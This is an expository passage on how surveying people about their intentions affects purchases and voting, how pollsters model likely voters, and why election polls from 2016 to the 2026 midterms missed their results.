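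The comparison uses predicted intentions for both groups, even though the surveyed group had stated its intentions, because stated intentions contain reporting errors that weaken their measured link with purchases. Comparing stated intentions in one group with predicted intentions in the other would confuse this difference in measurement with an effect of the survey.

They applied the method to three field studies, on online groceries, cars and personal computers, each with a comparison group of similar consumers who had not been surveyed. On average, the correlation between latent intentions and purchases was 58 per cent higher among surveyed consumers. If the correlation was .30 in the comparison group, it would be about .47 in the surveyed group, and intentions would account for 22 per cent of the variation in purchases instead of 9 per cent. A researcher who studied only surveyed people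 would then overestimate how much of the variation intentions explain among everyone else by a factor of about two and a half. In one of the three studies, the stronger correlation explained the survey's whole effect, and there was no general shift in purchases.

These results depend on assumptions about latent intentions. The same facts must predict intentions equally well in both groups, and the Seattle turnout figures suggest this is doubtful if the surveyed group includes only willing respondents. Earlier purchases may also affect later ones through habit, without any intention. This does little harm if habit is equally strong in both groups, but if it is stronger among people who answer surveys, the difference will look like an effect of the question. Finally, the answers must reflect what people intended before the interview. Someone who had never thought about buying a computer may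 form an intention on hearing the question, and the first stage would then count it as one they already had.

### Cars and computers

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, had already found signs of both effects in panels of households questioned about cars and computers. Asking people once about their buying intentions made them more likely to buy later. In a sample of over 40,000, it raised car purchases over the following six months by more than 35 per cent. The absolute increase was small because few households buy a car in any six months. If 3 per cent would have bought one anyway, the question would add about one buyer per hundred households.

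People with low intentions showed the opposite effect, becoming less likely to buy the more often they were asked. Repeated questioning therefore seems to strengthen the link between intention and purchase more than it changes purchasing overall. This is a problem for forecasts based on long-running panels. People who don't intend to buy usually make most of the purchases, so if repeated interviews have lowered their purchase rate, applying that rate to people who have never been interviewed will miss many buyers.

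Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product. They are therefore most likely to distort forecasts for unfamiliar products, for which the forecaster also has the fewest past sales to check the rates against.

### The voting experiment of 1984

The most cited evidence that asking about an intention changes behaviour comes from a very small experiment. On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues telephoned 60 Ohio State University students who were registered to vote on campus. The callers asked all of them whether they knew where and when to vote. They then asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote and, if so, what their most important reason was. All 32 said they would vote.

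According to the official records, 26 of the 32 voted (81 per cent), compared with 16 of the other 28 (57 per cent). A few students said they had voted elsewhere, and the gap was between 23 and 25 points depending on how the researchers counted them. Because the groups were small, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so the result is consistent with any effect from almost nothing to more than 40 points. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that the result would have fallen just short of the usual standard of significance under a more conservative version of their test. In a similar experiment with 62 unregistered students a month earlier, those who predicted whether they would register were about 10 points more likely to do so, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

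### Larger turnout experiments

The follow-up experiments in Seattle gave mixed results. In November 1986 callers asked some registered voters to predict whether they would vote, asked others which Senate candidate they preferred, and called a comparison group only after the election. Turnout did not differ between the groups. The researchers pointed out that 87 per cent of the comparison group had voted, which left little room for turnout to rise.

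Greenwald and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 451 people before a primary election in September 1987, when they expected low turnout. About 41 per cent of those assigned to make a prediction voted, compared with 34 per cent of the rest, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Almost all of it came from people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. In that group, 32 of the 54 assigned to make a prediction voted, compared with 24 of the other 72. The researchers had not expected the effect to be limited to people who voted moderately often, so this result needed a new test.

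In 2003, Smith, Gerber and Orlich's *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* repeated the Ohio experiment with a larger group that was more representative of American voters, and found no evidence of the effect. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, callers in a New England town contacted voters before the presidential primary of March 2000. They asked some to predict whether they would vote, some to give a reason to vote, some to do both and some to do neither. This separated two questions that the Ohio callers had asked together. Neither question affected turnout, alone or in combination, and the result was the same for people with weak, moderate and strong voting records.

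The last finding is also some evidence against the idea that asking about an intention tightens its link to behaviour. People with strong voting records are more likely to intend to vote, so a question that made people follow their intentions should have raised turnout among them and lowered it among people who rarely vote. The experiment found neither change, but it might have missed a small one, and voting history is only a rough measure of intention.

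In the largest test, *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) randomly assigned 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania to receive one of three kinds of phone call or no call before the 2008 primary. The standard call reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. The second added a question about whether they intended to vote. The third also asked them to plan the trip by naming a time, a starting point and what they expected to be doing just beforehand. Callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists, so the researchers used the random assignment to estimate the effect on those they reached.

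| Call | Effect on turnout among people reached | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | −0.2 points | 1.5 |
| Reminder and intention question | +2.0 points | 1.5 |
| Reminder, intention question and plan | +4.1 points | 1.7 |

Asking people whether they would vote raised turnout by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the effect could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5, but not with the 23-point rise found in Ohio. Nickerson and Rogers took this as support for the view that researchers can no longer reproduce the Ohio effect. Asking people to make a plan worked better, but only in households with a single eligible voter, where it raised turnout by 9.1 points. People who lived with other voters were more likely to have a plan already. A survey that asks when and where people will vote, or which dealer they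 will visit, may therefore change behaviour more than one that asks only whether they will act.

Some of the later evidence is positive. *Nudging Turnout* (Goldstein, Imai and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments run during the German election of 2005 and the American midterms of 2006. Asking people whether they intended to vote raised turnout on election day if the election was days away, but not if it was months away. It also increased early voting, which people can do on any of several days. If this pattern is general, a poll taken in the last week before an election is more likely to affect whether its respondents vote than one taken months earlier.

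### Averages across many studies

Reviews that combine many experiments report the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average difference of 0.24. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50 to about 61 per cent, or from 10 to about 15 per cent. The effect was larger for students and for behaviours that were easy or socially desirable.

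In *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues also reached a favourable conclusion, though they noted how much the results varied with the question and the behaviour. According to UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), their review covered 104 studies with more than two million participants and concluded that asking can produce consistent, significant changes in behaviour. Publication bias can still inflate the average effect in a review this large, because researchers may leave disappointing experiments unpublished.

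*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants, on behaviours from flossing to cancer screening. The average effect of asking was only 0.06 standard deviations, which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 53, or one of 10 per cent to about 11. The paper also found evidence of bias. The average effect was −0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Registering plans makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

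Miles and colleagues still concluded that the effect is real, because the trials with the lowest risk of bias on other criteria gave an average effect of 0.07. The registered trials are a strong reason for doubt, since they included more than half of all participants. But they were few, their results varied, and they tested particular behaviours such as bowel cancer screening and organ donation, so they do not prove that asking a question never has an effect.

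Researchers also don't know why a question would change behaviour. One theory is that it brings a person's attitude to mind, so that they act on it more consistently. If so, questions should discourage people with negative attitudes, and some experiments have found that they do. Another theory is that people feel uncomfortable when they fall short of their own standards, which would mainly increase behaviour that people approve of. A third is that imagining an action makes it easier to carry out. Wood and colleagues checked whether effects were larger where each theory predicted and found little support for any of them. However, they could only test the theories indirectly, for example by using outside ratings of how people probably felt about a behaviour.

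### The size of the problem for forecasters

The best current estimate for voting and health behaviours is that asking people about their intentions raises the share who act by an average of between 0 and about 3 percentage points, when roughly half would act anyway. An error of that size matters in a precise turnout forecast, but it explains little of the larger forecasting errors. Even a 3-point effect would account for only about a tenth of the 28-point gap between reported turnout in Delavande and Manski's 2008 panel and the national rate.

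The evidence for purchases is older and comes largely from one group of researchers, but it shows bigger effects than the turnout and health experiments. Those experiments do not refute it, because most of them measured only the average change in behaviour. Asking people about their intentions can make their behaviour match those intentions more closely without changing the average, as in the example above. Intentions then look more informative than they are. The risk of this error is greatest in studies that judge a survey by what its own respondents later bought.

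A company with its own sales records can measure the general shift by leaving a random group of customers out of the survey and comparing their purchases with those of everyone it tried to interview. Both groups must be large. If 3 per cent of customers would buy anyway and the survey raised this by a third, or 1 point, a comparison of 1,000 customers with 1,000 others would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. With 10,000 in each group, it would be about 0.26 points. If many customers refuse the interview, the groups must be larger still. The company could not detect a tighter link between intention and purchase this way, because it would not know which of the omitted customers intended to buy. It would need the two-stage method, with its assumptions, to do that.

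## Predicting who will turn out to vote

Pollsters have to forecast turnout to forecast an election result, because some of each candidate's supporters will not vote. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 supporters of A, who each have an 80 per cent chance of voting, and 500 supporters of B, who each have a 60 per cent chance. Weighting each person by their chance of voting gives the correct forecast of 400 votes for A and 300 for B, or 57 per cent for A. A pollster who ignores turnout would report a tie, as would one who counts only people with a better than even chance of voting, because that includes all 1,000. Raising the cutoff to 70 per cent would exclude all of B's supporters and give A 100 per cent of the vote.

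Differences of this kind can change who appears to be winning. Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) describes a survey of registered voters before the US House elections of 2014, in which 42 per cent preferred the Democratic candidate and 38 per cent the Republican. Only 61 per cent of the Democrats' supporters went on to vote, compared with 73 per cent of the Republicans'. Multiplying these figures gives

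42 × 0.61 = 25.6 and 38 × 0.73 = 27.7.

Among the people who would actually vote, the Republicans were therefore already about 3 points ahead when the survey took place.

Turnout is also one of the best tests of stated intentions, because American states keep public records of who voted, though not of whom they chose. Researchers can match respondents to these records rather than rely on what they say afterwards. In the 2014 survey, 75 per cent of registered voters later said that they had voted, but only 63 per cent had a validated vote. The matching probably missed some real votes, since people who said they had voted but had no record of it tended to have moved more recently than confirmed voters. Pew Research Center still used the records because it judged overreporting to be the larger problem.

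### Self-predictions and official records

*Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared people's predictions of whether they would vote with official records, using seven telephone surveys totalling 29,403 interviews. Five of the surveys preceded the 2008 presidential election. The sixth was done in the five days before New Jersey's 2009 election and covered only Black and Hispanic people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. The seventh preceded Wisconsin's 2011 recall elections, in which voters decided whether to remove state senators. The table gives the share of each group that voted, with the number of people in brackets.

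| Answer | President, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (or the most certain answer) | 86.7% (9,272) | 45.8% (8,798) | 82.7% (4,021) |
| Probably | 74.4% (1,004) | not offered | 59.6% (282) |
| 50-50 | 66.7% (417) | not offered | 45.3% (232) |
| No | 54.7% (201) | 29.3% (3,149) | 39.5% (473) |
| Don't know | 76.3% (131) | 42.4% (1,318) | 51.1% (92) |
| Everyone | 84.1% (11,025) | 41.5% (13,265) | 75.1% (5,100) |

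People who gave more confident answers were more likely to vote in all three elections, but the answers were poorly calibrated. In New Jersey, fewer than half of the people who said yes went on to vote, which is outside Manski's bounds even though the election was at most five days away. The callers had opened by saying they wanted to encourage people to vote, which would have made it awkward to say no.

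In 2008, about 1,230 of the 9,272 people who said they were almost certain to vote did not, and about the same number voted among the 1,753 who had given other answers. Because these errors cancelled out almost exactly, a pollster who counted only the "almost certain" answers would have forecast the total correctly while being wrong about more than a fifth of the individuals. In Wisconsin the same method would have overestimated turnout by about 4 points. In New Jersey it would have predicted turnout of 66 per cent instead of 41.5, because people who said they would vote but didn't outnumbered those who gave another answer but did vote by three to one.

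A forecast can get total turnout right but still be wrong about what kinds of people vote. In 2008, 58 per cent of voters were registered with a party, compared with 42 per cent of non-voters. Predicted voters and predicted non-voters hardly differed, at 56 and 55 per cent. People without a party, Black people and younger people were more likely to say they would vote and then not vote. "Unbiased" in the paper's title refers to this similarity between predicted voters and predicted non-voters, which is misleading because actual voters and non-voters differ.

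The high turnout among people who said no in 2008 is hard to reconcile with Delavande and Manski's panel, where only 5 per cent of those who said they would "definitely not" vote in the same election reported voting. The panel's members were paid to answer online, whereas the others were telephoned unexpectedly, and some may have said no to end the call. Rogers and Aida doubted this, because turnout was lower among people who said no than among those who said "50-50". But that would also be true if only some of the people who said no were insincere. Others may have been expressing disgust with politics, or may not have foreseen how much the campaign would affect them.

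### Past turnout as a predictor

Voting records predicted turnout better than people's own predictions did. People who had voted in both of two earlier elections but said they would not vote this time were more likely to vote than people who had missed both but said they would vote.

| Group | President, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, had voted in neither earlier election | 65% | 40% | 56% |
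| Said no, had voted in both | 76% | 66% | 82% |

The groups in the second row had only 70 to 122 people each, but the pattern was the same each time. In statistical models that also included age and gender, self-predictions accounted for 4.0 per cent of the variation in turnout in 2008, past votes for 10.8 per cent, and the two together for 12.3 per cent. For Wisconsin, the figures were 13.6, 18.1 and 22.1 per cent.

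The paper's title is a little too harsh, because intentions can still separate people with the same voting record. Among people in Wisconsin who had missed both earlier elections, 56 per cent of those who said they would definitely vote did so, compared with 16 per cent of those who said they would not. Forecasters who have voting records should therefore still ask people whether they intend to vote.

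People seem to know their own voting record but make poor use of it when predicting whether they will vote. In Wisconsin, 80 per cent correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election that April. Callers asked a random half of respondents to recall this before predicting whether they would vote in the next election. This made no difference, with 80.4 per cent predicting correctly in this group and 80.3 per cent in the other. Predictions in 2008 also did not become more accurate over the five months before the election, so a lack of information about the campaign is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

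A listener can sometimes tell when someone's intention to vote is weak. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* (Rogers) describes two later studies in which most people who said they would vote did not. In the first study, those the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those they rated as unlikely to. The callers were apparently responding to signs of uncertainty and deception in people's voices, which a record of the answers alone would not contain.

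### How likely voter models work

Because so many people say they will vote, pollsters use a likely voter model to select or weight respondents. Paul Perry of the polling firm Gallup developed the best-known version, a set of questions about voting, in the 1950s and 1960s. Pew Research Center tested a version with seven questions. The questions cover how much thought people have given to the election, whether they have ever voted in their district, how closely they follow public affairs, how often they vote, whether they voted in the last presidential election, how likely they are to vote this time, and how they rate their chance of voting on a ten-point scale.

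Respondents get a point for each answer that suggests they will vote, such as a 9 or 10 on the ten-point scale. Those aged 18 to 21 get extra points because they have had fewer chances to vote. People who are not registered, or who say they definitely won't vote, get zero. The pollster then estimates turnout from similar past elections, adjusts the estimate for the current campaign, and keeps respondents from the highest score down until they make up that share of the sample. In the 2014 survey, 48 per cent of registered voters scored 7 and 15 per cent scored 6. To match an expected turnout of 60 per cent, the pollster counts everyone who scored 7 and gives each person who scored 6 a weight of 12/15, or 0.8.

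A cutoff like this excludes many people who vote and includes some who don't. People who scored 5 or less cast 22 per cent of the validated votes in 2014, while 17 per cent of those who scored 7 did not vote. The choice of cutoff also affects the result, because the top scorers favoured the Republicans and most people who scored 5 or 6 favoured the Democrats. The index gave a tie when expected turnout was set at 60 per cent of registered voters, a Republican lead of 3 points at 50 per cent, and a Republican lead of 5 points at 45 per cent. The 3-point lead was correct, but 63 per cent of the sample voted, so a pollster who had known the sample's turnout would have chosen a worse cutoff.

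Probabilistic weighting replaces the cutoff with a weight for each respondent, equal to their estimated probability of voting. The pollster matches a survey from an earlier election to voting records, estimates how strongly each answer is related to turnout, and uses those estimates to calculate probabilities for new respondents. This extends the conversion rates used in sales forecasting to several answers at once, and it also works only if the rates stay stable between elections.

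Pollsters can also add each person's voting history from a voter file, a database compiled from the states' public records. Among registered voters in the 2014 survey, 84 per cent of those with a record of voting in 2010 voted in 2014, compared with 36 per cent of those without one. Some companies that sell these files include a ready-made turnout score. Echelon Insights (2017), a polling firm, described using such scores to balance the sample before analysing the answers, so that it contains the expected mix of frequent and occasional voters. However, voter files under-represent poorer people and people who move often, and many people reached by calling random numbers will not give the name and address needed to find their record.

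### Pew's comparison of the models

Pew Research Center compared 16 versions of these methods on the same 2,424 registered voters, interviewed before and after the 2014 election. In the pre-election interviews, Republicans led by 3 points among the people who went on to vote, and Pew wanted the methods to reproduce that lead. The actual Republican margin was nearly 6 points, partly because undecided voters later moved towards the party, a shift that turnout models could not have predicted.

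The table shows the leads from the main versions. The cutoffs are based on an assumed turnout of 60 per cent. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into groups with similar turnout.

| Method | Seven questions | Plus demographics and politics | Seven questions plus voting history |
|---|---|---|---|
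| Perry-Gallup index, cutoff | Tie | not tested | Republicans +1 |
| Logistic regression, cutoff | Democrats +2 | Republicans +2 | Republicans +2 |
| Logistic regression, weights | Democrats +2 | Republicans +2 | Tie |
| Random forest, cutoff | Republicans +1 | Republicans +7 | Republicans +6 |
| Random forest, weights | Republicans +1 | Republicans +6 | Republicans +3 |

Every method was closer to the target than the unadjusted sample, in which the Democrats led by 4 points. Adding voting history moved every estimate in the table towards the Republicans, and most of them closer to the target. A commercial turnout score used as a weight gave the Republicans a 4-point lead. More information did not always help, since the random forest badly overshot the target when it also used demographics and political views.

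Weighting had no clear advantage over a cutoff, unlike in the example of 1,000 people. In that example, all of a candidate's supporters had the same chance of voting, so a cutoff kept all of them or none. Real supporters of each party range from near-certain voters to near-certain non-voters. A cutoff therefore has much the same effect as weighting, because it removes more people from the party with lower turnout.

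The test favoured the statistical models, because the researchers estimated them from turnout in the same election they tested them on. A pollster in September 2014 would have had to use estimates from an earlier year. The Perry-Gallup index was not estimated from that election's turnout, and it had been accurate in many elections over several decades. Voting patterns can also change between elections. Some Republican pollsters went wrong in 2012 because they underestimated turnout among Black voters. One low-turnout midterm election is not enough to choose between the models, though the gain from using voting history agrees with Rogers and Aida's results from three other elections.

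### Percent-chance polls in 2008 and 2012

If people can report their own chance of voting, a pollster may not need a separate turnout model. In 2008, Delavande and Manski asked members of the American Life Panel, run by the research organisation RAND, both verbal and percent-chance questions. This allowed them to compare the two types.

Percentage answers predicted votes for Obama better than verbal answers did in early August, when many people were unsure. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .223 for percentages and .240 for verbal answers. By mid-September the two were about equal, and in late October verbal answers were better, with an error of .140 compared with .157 for percentages. Using both kinds of answer gave the smallest errors throughout. The comparison covered only people who reported voting, so it tested how well the answers predicted which candidate people chose,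 not whether they voted.

Repeated interviews also identified the people whose choice was uncertain. Of 867 people who answered in all seven waves, 781 consistently leaned towards or away from Obama, and almost all of those who voted followed that leaning. The other 86 wavered or remained undecided. Since the two consistent groups were close in size, those 86 would have decided an election held within the panel.

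RAND used the same kind of question for a full election poll in 2012 (Gutsche, Kapteyn and colleagues, 2013, *The RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll*). It invited 3,667 panel members to answer once a week, a seventh of them each day. Members gave their chance of voting, their chance of choosing each candidate and each candidate's chance of winning. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population's demographics and its 2008 vote, then used the first two answers to forecast the result.

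People who said in late July that they were unlikely to vote turned out more often than they had predicted. A line fitted to the data gave someone who had said zero a 13 per cent chance of voting. By late October the fitted line was within 3 points of perfect calibration at both ends of the scale. The final forecast put Obama 3.3 points ahead, and he won by 3.9. It was among the most accurate forecasts of the year, but this was partly luck, because the estimated lead had a standard error of at least about 1.7 points. As in 2008, the researchers relied on respondents' own reports of whether and how they had voted.

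The forecast was accurate even though turnout was much higher in the panel than in the electorate, where it was 58.7 per cent. Overestimating turnout does little harm if the overestimate is proportionally the same on both sides. In the opening example, raising the chances of voting from .8 and .6 to 1 and .75 still gives A 57 per cent. But if only B's supporters overstate their chance, saying .8 instead of .6, the forecast becomes a tie. Gutsche and colleagues found that errors in people's stated chance of voting were unrelated to which candidate they preferred, which helps explain why the forecast of the lead was accurate.

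### The USC panel from 2016

Arie Kapteyn, one of the researchers behind the RAND poll, used the method again in 2016 at the University of Southern California (USC). According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the USC Dornsife/L.A. Times Daybreak tracking poll works* (2016), the new panel had about 3,000 members recruited at random from American households, and more than 400 answered each day. The three questions were almost the same as in 2012.

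The poll showed Donald Trump ahead and won praise when he became president, but it was forecasting the national popular vote, which Hillary Clinton won by about two points. In the Los Angeles Times' *The man behind the USC/L.A. Times poll that predicted Trump winning* (2016), Kapteyn credited the percent-chance questions, which let people express doubt about their choice and let the poll use everyone's answers instead of discarding unlikely voters. He suggested that other pollsters look at their likely voter models. His argument for the questions may be right, but the poll is poor evidence for it because it got the popular vote winner wrong.

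The main suspected causes of the poll's error were its sample and weights. Data Skeptic's *Everything I've learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll* quotes Jill Darling, the survey's director, on a rural bias in the data. The poll also weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, much as the RAND poll had used votes from 2008. The economist Ernie Tedeschi found that different weights brought the result closer to other polls, but admitted that he might have reached the right answer by accident. Darling said that removing the 2012 weights would fix the problem only superficially, and that removing them and correcting the rural bias would have greatly overstated Clinton's support.

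Weighting by a remembered vote is risky because small errors of memory can cause large errors in the forecast. Suppose a sample, like the population, is split evenly between people who voted for the winner last time and people who voted for the loser. If 5 per cent of the loser's voters now say they chose the winner, the winner appears to have 52.5 per cent of the sample. A pollster who weights this back to 50 per cent reduces the real share of the winner's voters to 47.6 per cent. If everyone then votes for the same party as before, the forecast will put last time's loser almost 5 points ahead when the race is tied. In the RAND panel, about 10 per cent of people who reported their 2008 vote both at the time and in 2012 gave inconsistent answers.

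USC Dornsife, the college that ran the poll, later said that it had found and corrected the error. For 2020 the researchers kept the percent-chance questions. USC Dornsife said at the relaunch that they had also added a forced-choice question and questions about how people's social contacts and state would vote. The Los Angeles Times' *The USC Daybreak presidential poll* (2020) shows Joe Biden ahead of Trump by 10.9 points, with 53.5 per cent to 42.6. Biden won by about 4.5 points. The poll, which had erred in Trump's favour in 2016, therefore overstated Biden's lead in 2020, even though the panel had grown and the researchers had worked on the earlier problem.

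Even if respondents report their chances of voting perfectly, a forecast can still be wrong if the weights do not capture how people missing from the sample differ from them. Darling (2021) reports in *Experiences with U.S. National Election Polling in 2016 and 2020* that only 14 per cent of those invited joined the USC panel.

The questions about other people were more accurate. While votes were still being counted, USC Dornsife (2020) reported that the question about social contacts had predicted a much closer race and might be the most accurate of the four types. USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the same university, later confirmed that asking about contacts or about the respondent's state had predicted the national vote better than asking people how they themselves would vote. Respondents know something about friends and neighbours who would never join a panel, so their answers can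 partly make up for an unrepresentative sample.

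## Why election polls miss the result

A pollster can forecast turnout correctly and still miss the result. The people who answer may vote differently from those who don't, and some respondents will misreport their choice or change their minds. The margin of error published with a poll allows for none of this. It covers only sampling chance, the difference one would expect between a random sample and the population it came from. For a poll of 800 people and a candidate with about half the vote, it is

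1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points in either direction. If sampling were the only source of error, 95 out of 100 such polls would come within 3.5 points of the candidate's true share. A point too many for one candidate is usually a point too few for the other, so the margin for the lead is about 7 points.

### Actual and stated error

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls that ended in the last three weeks of the campaign with the results of 608 American contests between 1998 and 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error implied.

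| Contest | Typical error | Expected from sampling alone | 95% margins that included the result | Average error shared by polls of one contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.5 points | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Part of the gap comes from how pollsters calculate the margin of error. Most use the formula for a simple random sample, even though they weight their respondents and weighting makes the estimate less certain. For some leading polls, allowing for the weights would widen the margin of error by 30 per cent. An increase of that size would raise the expected error for Senate polls from 2.0 to only about 2.6 points.

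Voters changing their minds during the campaign explains little of the remaining error, because polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. A swing in the last few days could still have affected the accuracy of both.

### Why averaging doesn't remove shared error

The result of a poll can be written as

poll result = true share + shared error + the poll's own error.

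Suppose every poll of a contest shares the same 2-point error, and each poll also has its own independent error, typically 2 points. Averaging *k* polls divides the typical independent error by √*k* but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the typical total error is √(2² + 2²/*k*) points.

| Polls averaged | Independent error | Shared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
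| 16 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If all the errors were independent, the average of 100 polls would have a margin of error of 0.4 points, but it is typically wrong by 2 points.

Polls share errors because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, use similar likely voter models and correct their samples in similar ways. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 93 per cent of final national polls in 2020 and 88 per cent in 2016 overstated support for the Democratic candidate, whereas independent errors would have fallen more evenly on both sides of the result.

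Polling errors are also correlated across contests. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between errors for different offices in the same state. In 2016, polls in several decisive states all understated support for Trump, so Clinton's small leads there were much less secure than they seemed. The day before the election, the New York Times put her chance of winning at 85 per cent.

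A sales forecaster can subtract a bias that stays the same from year to year, but polling bias is harder to correct because its direction changes. From 1998 to 2014, polling errors were centred near zero overall, with no lasting lean towards either party. If a poll's bias is constant, it cancels out when the pollster only wants to know whether a candidate is gaining or losing support.

### The record from 2016 to 2024

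The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters and survey researchers, appoints a task force to examine the polls after each presidential election. In *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) recalculated the errors for earlier years using the same method as for 2024. The figures below are errors in the lead, for polls from the last two weeks before each election. A plus sign means the polls overstated the Democrats' position.

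| Year | Average error, all contests | Direction, all contests | Direction, national presidential | Direction, state presidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | +3.1 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 5.3 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 3.3 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +2.6 |

In the midterms between these elections, the average lean was close to zero, at +0.1 in 2018 and −0.6 in 2022.

The task force on the 2016 polls found two main causes for the errors in state polls. First, some voters decided late. About 13 per cent of Wisconsin voters chose a candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. If these voters had been evenly split before, their decisions would have moved the lead by about 4 points. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) also attributes a sizeable part of that year's bias to undecided voters. Second, college graduates were more likely to answer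 polls and to support Clinton, and many state pollsters had not weighted their results by education. Turnout may also have contributed. Most of the task force's tests found no sign of "shy" Trump supporters who hid their choice from interviewers.

Many more pollsters then began weighting by education, according to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, but the polls did worse in 2020. The task force on that election ruled out the causes of the 2016 error, since few voters decided late and most polls now adjusted for education. Errors in the assumed mix of ages and races were too small to explain the miss. It also seemed unlikely that Trump supporters had hidden their preference, because polls overstated support for Democrats by even more in contests where Trump was not a candidate.

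The remaining possible explanation was that Trump's supporters were less likely to answer polls than similar people who supported Biden. The task force could not prove this because it did not know how the people who didn't answer had voted.

Demographic weighting cannot correct this kind of nonresponse. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters in some group support the Republican and 40 per cent the Democrat, but 4 per cent of the Republican's supporters answer the poll, compared with 5 per cent of the Democrat's. The Republican's share among respondents will be

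(0.60 × 0.04) / (0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.545.

The Republican's lead in the group appears to be 9 points instead of 20. If the group makes up too little of the sample, the pollster can give its members more weight, but the lead among them will still appear to be 9 points.

In 2024 the average error fell to 3.3 points, and polls of the presidential race in individual states were the most accurate since 1944. They still leaned towards the Democrats for the third presidential election running. According to Pasek and colleagues, this was because polls reached too few Republicans in Republican areas, overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters, and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote in 2024. Many of these voters were Republicans. Turnout also rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden, while most pollsters assumed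 it would follow much the same pattern as in 2020. This mismatch explained a moderate share of the lean. The task force saw no major event in the final days that might have changed people's minds.

The polls' results were also unusually similar. In the swing states, they typically differed from the average by 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020, and some observers suspected pollsters of adjusting their figures to match one another. If so, each new poll should have been closer to those published just before it than to those published just after. Pasek and colleagues found no such difference. They concluded that the polls agreed because more pollsters were using the same political information in their samples and weights. This makes individual polls steadier, but an error in the shared method will affect every poll that uses it.

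### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls missed in the other direction. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that they correctly showed the Democrats ahead but generally understated the party's advantage. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss in either direction of 2.8 points since 1998. Only the misses in 2020, 1998 and 2016 were larger. National polls on the House vote gave the Democrats a lead of about 9 points, but they were on course to win by about 14. They also beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by almost 10 points in Georgia.

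Morris, who runs a poll, blames turnout models for most of the miss. In September and October, respondents who said they would "definitely" vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. They had preferred Harris to Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, close to the margin of about 5 points in a large survey of people who voted in 2026. If the poll had been missing Democrats, this group should have looked too Republican.

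The same evidence makes a late swing unlikely to be the main cause. In Morris's final poll, which ended two weeks before the election, 9 per cent of the Trump voters who were sure to vote already backed a Democrat for the House, compared with 7 per cent in the survey of actual voters.

Morris concedes that comparing past votes could miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats being less willing to answer. The figures on switching count against this, but both come from surveys, which could be missing the same people. They also come mainly from one pollster, and chance alone could shift the lead in one poll by several points. Keeter's article adds some support, since Democrats were more willing than Republicans to take polls in 2026, so a simple shortage of Democratic respondents cannot explain why polls understated the Democrats' lead.

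Differences between pollsters also suggest that methods mattered. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared the final polls of five firms in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena were wrong about the lead by an average of 2.1 points and Emerson by 7.2, though Emerson polled only four of the races. Every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrats' margin.

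According to Morris, the turnout models that relied most on voting history seem to have been the least accurate. Voting history had improved predictions in the elections studied by Pew and by Rogers and Aida, but models that rely on it give a low chance of voting to anyone who has rarely voted. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, point to a surge of new and infrequent voters. Pollsters had underestimated such voters in 2024 as well. These voters leaned Republican in 2024 and heavily Democratic in 2026, so similar mistakes about turnout produced errors in opposite directions.

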